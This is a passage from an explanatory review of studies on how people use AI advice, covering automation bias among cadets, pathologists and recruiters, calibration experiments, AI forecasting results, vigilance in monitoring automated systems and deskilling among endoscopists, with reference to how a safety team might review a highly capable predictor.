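Both groups probably refused good advice less often than the last row suggests, because its figures seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have had it. Kahn and colleagues count 516, which is nearly all of them. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The study is good evidence that the cadets followed wrong advice less often, but it provides little evidence about how much good advice they refused.

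Kahn and colleagues suspect, but can't prove, that military training and teaching about AI helped the cadets. The cadets were also much better at the task, while the public did little better than chance during practice. Adjusting for practice results did not remove the difference between the groups, but the public took the survey three years earlier and in several countries, which could also explain the difference.

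Across the experiment, cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told it was still being tested (4.6%). The public switched about equally often in both cases. People who sensibly trust a well-tested adviser more can still be misled when, as here, the description of its testing is unrelated to whether its advice is right.

The advice was right only about half the time, so anyone who could identify the aircraft did best to ignore it. With a predictor that is nearly always right, the same reluctance to switch would cause more errors than it prevented.

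### Pathologists and the effect of expertise

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Their accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of consultations, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

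The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologist's own earlier estimate. The AI influenced the radiologists much less, although the two teams measured influence differently. Pathologists with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

Unlike the radiologists, these experts had no patient history to add, and they and the AI looked at the same image. They did better with the AI than without it, but they could have improved simply by copying an AI that was better than they were, so the result doesn't show that their judgement added anything to the AI's.

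Studies of automation bias often have conflicting results, and the choice of participants may be part of the reason. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts in the field on tasks that resembled their real work. Three of the nine also tested experts on such tasks, and they found much weaker bias than the other six.

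Thirteen studies that differ in many other ways can't establish this pattern, but it is plausible. Someone who wants to finish quickly and knows nothing about the subject has little reason to question a machine's advice. Professionals have more reason to, and the radiologists and the Colorado caseworkers show that they may give the advice too little weight instead.

Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people use AI more appropriately when they form a hypothesis before seeing its answer. But this helps only up to a point. Agarwal and colleagues' evidence of double counting comes partly from 35 radiologists in one part of the radiology experiment, who always diagnosed patients unaided before they saw the AI's probabilities.

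### What a safety team would have to go on

Motivation is the easiest of these conditions to meet. Safety researchers know their subject and care about the answer, unlike someone paid to label strangers' cases. But they may be short of time if their laboratory is competing with others, and the pathologists' errors grew under time pressure.

Independent evidence is much harder for a team to get. The screeners caught scores that were too low because they had information the tool didn't have. If the predictor has been given everything the team has read, the team has little to add beyond hunches and the results of any experiments it has run since.

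They may also know whether the context in the query is accurate. The Allegheny tool failed because it received the wrong figures. A predictor could likewise reason perfectly from a context that mistakenly describes tests of an earlier design as tests of the final one. An engineer who ran the tests would notice, but a reviewer who had read only the predictor's summary probably would not. People can catch this sort of mistake without being cleverer than the predictor, as long as they keep looking at the original records.

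The team would share nearly all its evidence with the predictor, a far larger overlap than the one that misled the radiologists. If the team also concludes that the design is safe, the probability should barely rise above the predictor's 0.98, though the team may well feel much surer. A disagreement would be more useful, because it would mean that one of them had missed or misread something.

The team has an advantage over the radiologists, who could not ask their AI why it gave 40%. The team can ask how the probability would change if a particular test had come out differently. If the 0.98 depends mostly on a test that also persuaded the team, its members know not to count that test twice.

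People who learned their profession before the predictor arrived will be best placed to catch its errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether screeners who started after the tool was introduced would have been as good at catching its errors, since the screeners they studied had practised reading the raw records without a score. The first researchers to use a superhuman predictor would have had that kind of practice, but their successors might not, even if the first group lost none of its skill.

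Finally, caseworkers visited the families whom the screeners referred, but the team would rarely learn whether it had been right to disagree with the predictor. Agarwal and colleagues could work out which cases to leave to the AI and which to a radiologist because they had the specialists' verdict on every patient. A laboratory would have to divide the work between its researchers and the predictor without such verdicts on the designs that matter most.

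## Forecasters and novices shown AI probabilities

People can use a well-calibrated probability to decide what to believe about one case. Such probabilities would be much more useful to a safety team if seeing many of them also improved its members' judgment when they worked alone. Researchers have tested this with medical images and found that the best-calibrated probabilities were not the best ones to learn from.

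### What novices learned from a model's probabilities

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment with 300 online novices. They gave the probability that the white blood cell in each image was a blast, a type of immature cell that indicates cancer when there are too many. Half the cells were blasts. Participants judged 100 images and saw the right answer after each one, then judged 100 more and saw an AI's answer after each one. Finally, they judged 180 images with no help or feedback. The researchers, who had registered their main analyses in advance, compared the first phase with the last.

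Everyone saw the output of the same image classifier, which was about 94% accurate, but each group of 100 saw it in a different form:

- **Cautious probabilities.** This was the model's original output. The researchers had trained it on the probability judgements of skilled people, so it expressed more doubt than its own accuracy justified.
- **Well-calibrated probabilities.** The researchers stretched the same numbers towards 0 and 1 until they matched the model's accuracy. The model was now at least 90% sure about more than 80% of the images.
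- **Categories.** Participants saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted each person's answers into five ranges, compared the average answer in each range with the share of cells that really were blasts, and averaged the squared differences. They measured discrimination by how far those shares were from 50%, again squared and averaged. The two measures combine into the Brier score, a person's average squared error:

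Brier score ≈ 0.25 + calibration error − discrimination

Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. In the first phase, the group that would later see cautious probabilities had a calibration error of 0.063 and a discrimination of 0.058, which gives a score of about 0.255. They put about 70% of cells in the right category, but were so overconfident that they scored no better than if they had answered 50% every time.

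| | Cautious | Well calibrated | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's calibration error | 0.036 | 0.005 | none shown |
| People's calibration error, first phase | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| People's calibration error, last phase | 0.041 | little change | little change |
| Cells in the right category, first phase | 70.3% | 69.2% | 67.3% |
| Gain by the last phase (percentage points) | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

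Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20. Their discrimination rose slightly, by 0.010, but not reliably more than in the other groups. Accuracy improved about equally in all three groups.

The researchers also fitted a line to the answers:

log-odds that the cell is a blast = *α* × log-odds of the person's answer + *β*

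An *α* below 1 means that the person's answers are too extreme. In the cautious group, *α* rose from 0.29 to 0.55. If we ignore *β*, which was small, then when a typical novice in this group said 90%, the cell was a blast about 65% of the time in the first phase and about 77% in the last, so they were still overconfident, but much less so.

People could have improved in this way by becoming less sure about everything or by learning which cells deserved doubt. To find out which, the researchers used the fitted line to correct each person's answers for overconfidence, then compared the corrected answers from the two phases. The correction cancels out any uniform shift towards 50%, so any remaining improvement must come from better judgement about particular cells. Very little improvement remained, and there was no obvious difference between people who had seen probabilities and people who had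 seen only categories. The novices had picked up how sure the model tended to be without learning which images were hard. The researchers made this exploratory comparison by looking at graphs, but its result agrees with those for accuracy and discrimination.

That is still useful. In the worked example, the laboratory could use a reviewer's objection because it knew how reliable the objection was. This would be harder with a reviewer who says 95% about everything. But a reviewer who learns to say 80% instead would still object to the same designs and understand them no better.

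The well-calibrated probabilities probably failed to help because they reflected the high confidence warranted by a model that is right 94% of the time, while novices were right only 70% of the time. The cautious model's probabilities were closer to the confidence that the novices' own accuracy warranted. The paper points out that a perfect model would always answer 0% or 100%, which amounts to telling people the right answer, and earlier studies found that this kind of feedback doesn't improve calibration. This complicates the plan to reason with a very capable predictor. On questions it can settle, a better predictor's calibrated probabilities are closer to 0% or 100%, so they show people less about how much to doubt themselves.

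A laboratory could deliberately display cautious numbers, but the researchers say their result does not justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. They want the calibrated probability to stay available and any version adjusted for teaching to be labelled as adjusted. They also cite earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI's displayed confidence was too high, because they trusted it more. Overstated confidence could therefore produce the best immediate decisions even if cautious numbers are better for learning.

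The experiment covered one visual task, one model and one session, typically about 48 minutes long, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other subject areas. Experts might also respond differently. If they start out less overconfident than the novices, a cautious display could make them too unsure.

### Borrowed confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had already found that an AI's confidence influences people's own confidence, which can do harm. Their 270 participants guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts such as age, education and occupation. They made 40 guesses alone, 40 alongside an AI and 40 more alone, and said how confident they were each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was also 80%. People working without it were right 64% of the time.

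During the second stage, people's average confidence in their own guesses moved towards the AI's, and it stayed closer in the third stage, after the AI had gone. The researchers found no significant difference between people who took the AI's advice and people who only watched it make the decisions. Their accuracy did not change. About three quarters of the participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so the closer they moved to it, the worse their calibration became. In the first stage, more accurate people had been slightly more confident, but by the second stage, confidence no longer indicated accuracy.

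Every participant saw the AI, so practice alone could have caused some of the change. The blood-cell experiment is better evidence that the AI's confidence matters, because it randomly assigned people to different displays. In both experiments, people seem to have adopted the AI's general level of confidence, which helped the novices who saw a cautious model and hurt most of the people who saw a confident one.

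People who pick up an AI's confidence don't necessarily defer to it. Among participants who received the AI's advice before making a final decision, those with worse calibration followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. Li and colleagues think the extra confidence made these participants stick to their own answers. A safety researcher who has spent months with a predictor that usually reports 98% confidence might likewise feel very sure of their own opinions, including those the predictor contradicts.

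Telling people immediately whether they were right weakened the effect. Participants who got this feedback showed no statistically clear change between the first and third stages. A team assessing new designs would seldom get such immediate feedback.

### Why a calibrated number can mislead a sensible person

People who keep their own confidence separate from the AI's and try to weigh the two can still make suboptimal decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to accept a statement when their own confidence in it or the AI's goes up. They prove that in some situations, no one who follows this rule can make the best decisions.

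In a small example adapted from their proof, a person and an AI judge 600 statements. The person's confidence that a statement is true is low, medium or high, and the AI's probability is 40%, 50% or 80%. Each filled cell in the table represents 100 statements and shows how many are true.

| Person's confidence | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | – | – |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | – |
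| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. For example, of the 300 statements it puts at 40%, 120 are true. The person's confidence is also reasonable, since the share of true statements rises from 20% to 50% to 60% as confidence goes up. Someone who follows only the AI, or only their own confidence, will classify 360 of the 600 statements correctly. The best possible use of both gets 480 right, but it requires the person, when highly confident, to accept the statements the AI puts at 40% and reject the ones it puts at 50%, which seems perverse. Someone who follows the sensible rule can get at most 420 right.

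The AI's 40% is an average over two groups of statements, one true 20% of the time and the other true 80% of the time, and the person's confidence distinguishes the two groups. Similarly, in the earlier case, the predictor's good average calibration hid a cluster of errors about new designs.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose asking for the person's confidence first and then calibrating the AI separately for each confidence level. In the example, a highly confident person would see 80% instead of 40%, and 20% instead of 50%. They could then get 480 right by accepting whatever the AI rates above 50%. The method makes good use of human judgement by turning it into an input. But because the number would already include the person's opinion, they would have no reason to weigh that opinion against it and would do best to defer. The method is also a form of multicalibration, so it has the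 same drawback for new kinds of system.

The paper tests for the problem in existing data on 471 people who dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed incomes. Seeing an AI's confidence made them more accurate on all four tasks, but recognising cities was the only task on which they did better than the AI alone. It was also the task where the AI's confidence fitted best with theirs. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that the better fit explains the result.

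In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran an experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw an AI's probability and could change their guess. For three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, and the researchers controlled how well its confidence matched people's by biasing which cards people saw. When people first guessed the less likely colour, those in the two groups with a good match switched at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the group with a poor match.

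That comparison is imperfect because the groups saw differently biased cards. A fourth group provides a better test. It saw cards with the same bias as the poor-fit group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's numbers using data on how confident people were. This improved final guesses by only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence was strong only for people whose first guess had been the better bet. The researchers expect a finer correction to help more, but so far the experiment provides less support for recalibration than for the theory behind it.

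### A good assistant and a deliberately bad one

Forecasters can discuss a question with a language model, which gives them reasons as well as a number. To see how much the quality of the advice matters, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) gave 991 people one of three assistants and asked them six questions about the following month, such as how many commercial flights would operate worldwide on 31 December 2023. Two assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models. The researchers instructed one to follow the practices of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had a much weaker model that did not give forecasts.

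The good assistant reduced people's average error by 24% compared with the control group, and the bad one reduced it by 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when the researchers asked the assistants for forecasts directly, the bad one was less accurate on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea by 471%, while the good one overestimated it by 20%.

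One question, about Bitcoin's network hash rate, accounts for much of this puzzle. The hash rate measures computing power and is a very large number, and some people may have given Bitcoin's price instead. The bad assistant pushed people towards higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the bad one by 29%, a significant difference. But the researchers excluded the question only after seeing the results, so another experiment needs to confirm the difference.

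Even then, the bad assistant helped a good deal. People may have noticed that it was overconfident and discounted its advice, but the experiment did not measure this. A simpler explanation is that many people had no idea of the scale of the answer. When asked directly for the number of flights a day worldwide, the bad assistant gave a forecast that was 46% too high, which still helps someone who doesn't know whether the number is ten thousand or a million. The people who used it did very well on that question. On the migration question they did hardly better than the control group, while people with the good assistant halved their error. Users of the bad assistant may have ignored its advice on migration, or the advice may have helped some of them and misled others.

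The results for groups fit the simpler explanation. Forecasters often pool their opinions by taking the median, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. With the Bitcoin question excluded, the bad assistant made individuals more accurate on average but the median forecast less accurate, with an error of 0.28 compared with 0.15 for the control group. An assistant that prevents wild guesses while pushing everyone in the same direction would have this effect. Five colleagues who all consulted it might agree closely and still be wrong, with no opposing errors to correct the median.

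Schoenegger and colleagues also expected less skilled forecasters to gain more, but found no sign that they did. The experiment had no group that worked entirely alone, so all these gains are relative to people with a weak assistant.

### How tempting it is to defer

In 2023, people had good reason to second-guess a language model's forecast. Schoenegger and Park found that the original GPT-4 did significantly worse than the median forecast of a human crowd. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as good as the best people on ordinary questions.

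The clearest comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that pits a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. The choice of bots matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

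In September 2026 a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other bots came second and fifth. It also notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and that the contest covers only four months, while many institutions need forecasts for years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters on a different set of questions.

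The difference in price may be even more persuasive. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A team that wants to think for itself could ask an AI a hundred narrower questions for a few hundred dollars, while putting them to superforecasters could cost a million. But the low price of AI forecasts also makes it hard to justify paying anyone for an independent forecast that will probably be no better.

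These records come mostly from questions unlike the team's conditional question of what will happen if someone builds a particular design. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

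Even a correct conditional forecast may not give the team the information it needs. Suppose a laboratory deploys only the systems that pass its tests. A predictor could then correctly give a high probability that a system is safe if the laboratory deploys it, because deployment would be evidence that the system had passed. But that probability is little guide to what would happen if the laboratory skipped the tests and deployed the system anyway. Someone who doesn't see the difference could take the forecast as permission to skip the tests.

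Professional forecasters already use AI for research. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats the company's system like another professional who helps him improve his predictions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who has worked with another such company, discusses how much human supervision these systems still need. It notes that they are sometimes too confident and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. A person is most likely to spot a missed connection after working on the question independently, but a ten-minute forecast makes it tempting to skip that work.

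## Recruiters, system monitors and endoscopists working with reliable aids

A safety team that skips its own analysis once or twice probably loses little, but the danger is that skipping becomes a habit. As an aid becomes reliable and familiar, people may check it less even though they still know how, or they may lose the ability to check (deskilling). They may also keep checking but find errors so rarely that nothing reminds them why they check. A laboratory would need to know which of these was happening, because deskilled staff would have to relearn how to check before they could start again.

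### Recruiters given better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he had each applicant's test results and knew which decisions were right. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others had an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that gave the correct decision. Dell'Acqua assigned recruiters to the groups at random and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without it, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

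Each figure for recruiters with an AI is the average for recruiters without one plus the estimated effect of that AI. The score in the last row also counts confidence, and runs from 1 (extremely confident and wrong) to 10 (extremely confident and right).

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| AI recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
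| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score including confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. They also scored 0.21 higher, though the evidence for this is borderline (a *p*-value of 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). They made the correct decision only one percentage point more often, which could easily be chance. That difference can add at most 0.09 to the score, so more than half of the gap must come from how confident the recruiters were. The experiment is good evidence that recruiters put in less effort with the better AI, but weak evidence that they made worse choices with it.

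The recruiters with the 85% AI did slightly better than those without AI on both measures, though not significantly. Some popular accounts report the opposite, such as Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, which quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none at all. Recruiters with the 85% AI also spent about as long on each application as those without AI. Recruiters with the weaker AI stand out in the table for spending much longer, perhaps because they knew that a quarter of its recommendations were wrong. This extra time fell from about 12 seconds per application in the first half of the main task to 8 in the second.

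Recruiters who had the 85%-accurate AI would have been right about ten points more often if they had always copied it. The figures in the table imply that they overruled it on about 26 of every 100 applications, correcting a mistake in about 8 and making a new one in about 18.

Experience helped recruiters work with the imperfect AI but not with the perfect one. Experienced recruiters made about three percentage points more correct decisions with the 75% AI than without AI, while inexperienced ones hardly gained. With the perfect AI, experienced recruiters gained 11 points and inexperienced ones 17. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, which held them back when the AI was always right.

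### Why an employer might want a less accurate AI

Dell'Acqua also offers a mathematical model in which better AI does lead to more mistakes. The AI gives each applicant a signal *s* between 0 and 1. If good and bad applicants are equally common, then

odds that the applicant is good = (*s* / (1 − *s*))^(*a* − 1)

where *a* is the AI's precision. When *a* is 1 the signal is useless, and as *a* grows it becomes more decisive. The recruiter can either accept the likelier answer or pay a cost to find out the truth. Suppose that finding out costs a tenth as much as a mistake. The recruiter will then check whenever they would otherwise be less than 90% sure. The model gives these results:

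| AI alone is right | Cases the recruiter checks | Final mistakes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 75% | 80% | 10 |
| 85% | 49% | 16 |
| 99% | 3% | 2 |

Moving from the 75% AI to the 85% AI saves about 310 checks per thousand applications and adds six mistakes. The recruiter is right to accept this trade, since 310 checks count as much as 31 mistakes. But an employer who is affected by the mistakes and doesn't notice the effort would prefer the worse AI. This conflict disappears again at 99%, where the AI makes so few errors that nobody needs to catch them. A very good predictor may be like the 99% AI on familiar questions but closer to the middle of the table on new kinds of design, where some checking is still worthwhile.

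The model assumes that a check always finds the right answer. The real recruiters were right only 72% of the time when they worked alone, less often than either imperfect AI. A team reviewing a superhuman predictor would probably be more like these recruiters than like the one in the model.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier economics paper by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an employer's choice between leaving a decision to an AI and leaving it to an employee. The AI's choices fit the organisation's aims better. But if the organisation also wants the employee to put effort into learning how good each option is, it becomes more likely to let the employee decide, to invest less in making the AI reliable, and to adopt an AI that may be biased.

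For example, suppose that learning about the options takes an employee 1 unit of effort and that making a better decision is worth 10 to them. If the AI decides 95% of cases, the employee's knowledge matters in only 5% of them, so it is worth 0.5 on average and the employee won't acquire it. If the AI decides only 80% of cases, the knowledge is worth 2 and the employee will acquire it. A biased AI could also lead the employee to learn about the options, because an employee who disliked its choices would have a reason to find out enough to make their own. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) quotes Athey as saying that organisations have to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job.

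A safety laboratory would have little use for a deliberately worse predictor, since it wants answers that people can't work out themselves. But the model does give the laboratory a reason to leave the final decision with people, even if the predictor would choose better, because people who decide have more reason to learn. This works only if they might overrule the predictor. If a committee always approves whatever the predictor favours, its members have no more reason to study a design than the employee whose AI settles nearly everything.

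### Failures that nobody is looking for

The recruiters knew that their AI made mistakes, and they judged every application, whereas someone who supervises a machine mostly waits for it to go wrong. In an experiment published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people noticed failures of an automated monitoring system. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others.

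After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. But when monitoring the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. The people who missed failures evidently still had the skill to catch them. They missed them because other tasks took their attention and a consistently reliable system gave them little reason to check it.

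Safety researchers will also have other things to do, and the predictor's developers will aim for steady reliability. Participants in the experiment watched for faults, which takes much less thought than assessing an argument. The experiment shows how quickly attention can move elsewhere, but a person who looks back at an argument may still be unable to tell that it is wrong.

Reviewers can also become less attentive when errors are rare. Suppose that a team receives 100 answers a month, of which 2% are wrong, and that checking an answer always reveals an error. Someone who checks every answer will find about two errors a month, while someone who checks one in ten will find about one every five months. If the predictor improves until only 0.2% of its answers are wrong, someone who checks every answer will also find about one error every five months, and so will be reminded just as rarely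 that the predictor can be wrong. In the earlier stopping model, a run of correct answers persuaded a reviewer to stop checking. Here the reviewer still checks, but may pay little attention after months without finding an error.

### Chatbots that were secretly right or wrong

People have less reason to look for errors in a language model's answer than in a bare number, because the answer comes with an explanation. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how readily people accept such answers by giving participants seven questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

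In the first experiment, 121 people answered alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates how often this happened, because people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, so some participants who agreed with the chatbot's wrong answer would have given that answer anyway. The effect on accuracy is better evidence. People were right 46% of the time without a chatbot, 71% when the chatbot was right and 32% when it was wrong. Since they consulted it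 on only about half of the questions, its effect on those questions must have been roughly twice as large as these differences.

The chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to receive more wrong answers. This resembles the borrowed confidence that Li and colleagues found, but here people could have caught the mistake themselves with a few seconds of arithmetic.

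A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell from 20% to 12% on questions where the chatbot was wrong, and from 80% to 71% where it was right. The time limit reduced accuracy somewhat more on the question people answered without a chatbot, from 47% to 33%. A laboratory in a hurry would therefore gain slightly more by deferring to a good predictor, which is part of why the habit is hard to resist.

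In a third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table shows how often participants answered correctly. The figures with a chatbot available include questions that participants answered without consulting it.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42% | 64% |
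| Chatbot available and right | 69% | 81% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31% | 46% |

People given rewards and feedback overruled the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of it. Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback reduce surrender but do not eliminate it. However, wrong chatbot answers still cut the share of correct answers by more than a quarter in both groups, compared with people's unaided answers. This comparison is rough because each person answered only one question without a chatbot, but much of the improvement may have come from people thinking harder in general.

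In the first two experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice in the first experiment, but test scores did not predict who followed the AI in the second.

These experiments can't show people gradually coming to surrender to a chatbot, because participants answered only seven questions and the chatbot was unreliable from the start. They show how participants already treated chatbots before the study. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be the best choice when the AI is better than the person, but participants in their experiments adopted its answers almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

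### When correcting the machine takes work

People may also accept a wrong answer because rejecting it takes extra effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) examined this directly in an experiment with 2,784 participants, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as evidence of automation bias. Participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse-gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Half of the participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong to reject it, while the others also had to type in the right figure.

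The extra work of typing a correction made participants less likely to reject suggestions, whether those were wrong or right. Participants who had to type corrections judged 68% of suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for the others, but this small difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis.

These roughly cancelled out because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. With a predictor that is wrong 2% of the time, most objections from a careless reviewer would be mistaken, so making it harder to object would probably improve the reviewer's overall accuracy. But the reviewer would also let through more of the rare errors they are there to catch. A laboratory that measured only overall accuracy could conclude that making it harder to object had helped.

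The kind of error mattered much more than the typing. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two digits in the wrong order, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. In another table the suggestion was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it. Seeing that it was right required knowing about two ways of measuring emissions from electricity. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not help. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying their best at a difficult task, though the bonus may also have been too small or too hard to win.

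Someone who looks carefully but doesn't understand the rules will miss a conceptual error, just as someone who doesn't look will. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most studies that found automation bias asked people to predict an outcome, a harder task that may itself increase the bias. A safety team would have to make such predictions, and the errors that mattered most would be conceptual.

Early mistakes by the AI did not make people more cautious. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this had no meaningful effect on how participants treated the remaining seven. Participants may have arrived with firm opinions about AI, or they may have judged each suggestion separately. People also can't learn caution from an error they don't notice. If they can catch only superficial errors, a predictor that makes only conceptual ones will always seem right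 to them.

### Whether endoscopists lost their skill

The evidence so far concerns how people work while they have an aid. Deskilling would show when they lose it. The best-known study of this in medicine comes from Poland, where AI helped doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. The AI marks possible growths on a screen as the doctor moves a camera through the bowel.

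Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of them (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found this to be the only study with direct evidence of deskilling.

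The review also explains that the study can't settle the matter because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the season or the mix of patients. For example, if doctors tended to use AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer to find. The association remained after a statistical adjustment for differences between the examinations, but the adjustment could account only for differences the researchers had recorded.

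Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed doctors for longer in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which covered 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
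|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. The less experienced group still seems to be ahead in the last column, mostly because doctors with higher detection rates performed more of the final examinations. Comparing each doctor's results with their own baseline shows almost no change.

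Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used AI to detect growths. If the Polish doctors carried this habit over to examinations without AI, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill at recognising them. The effect might then wear off once they stopped using AI.

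The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling, though. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. It counted only growths of at least 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. The experienced doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

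Another 2026 study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years after the introduction of AI. Pedersen and colleagues report that these doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, and that those who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve. But doctors tend to improve with three years of practice anyway, which could hide some loss of skill. The same problem affects the less experienced Norwegian doctors, who had been in the trial for nearly two years on average by its last phase.

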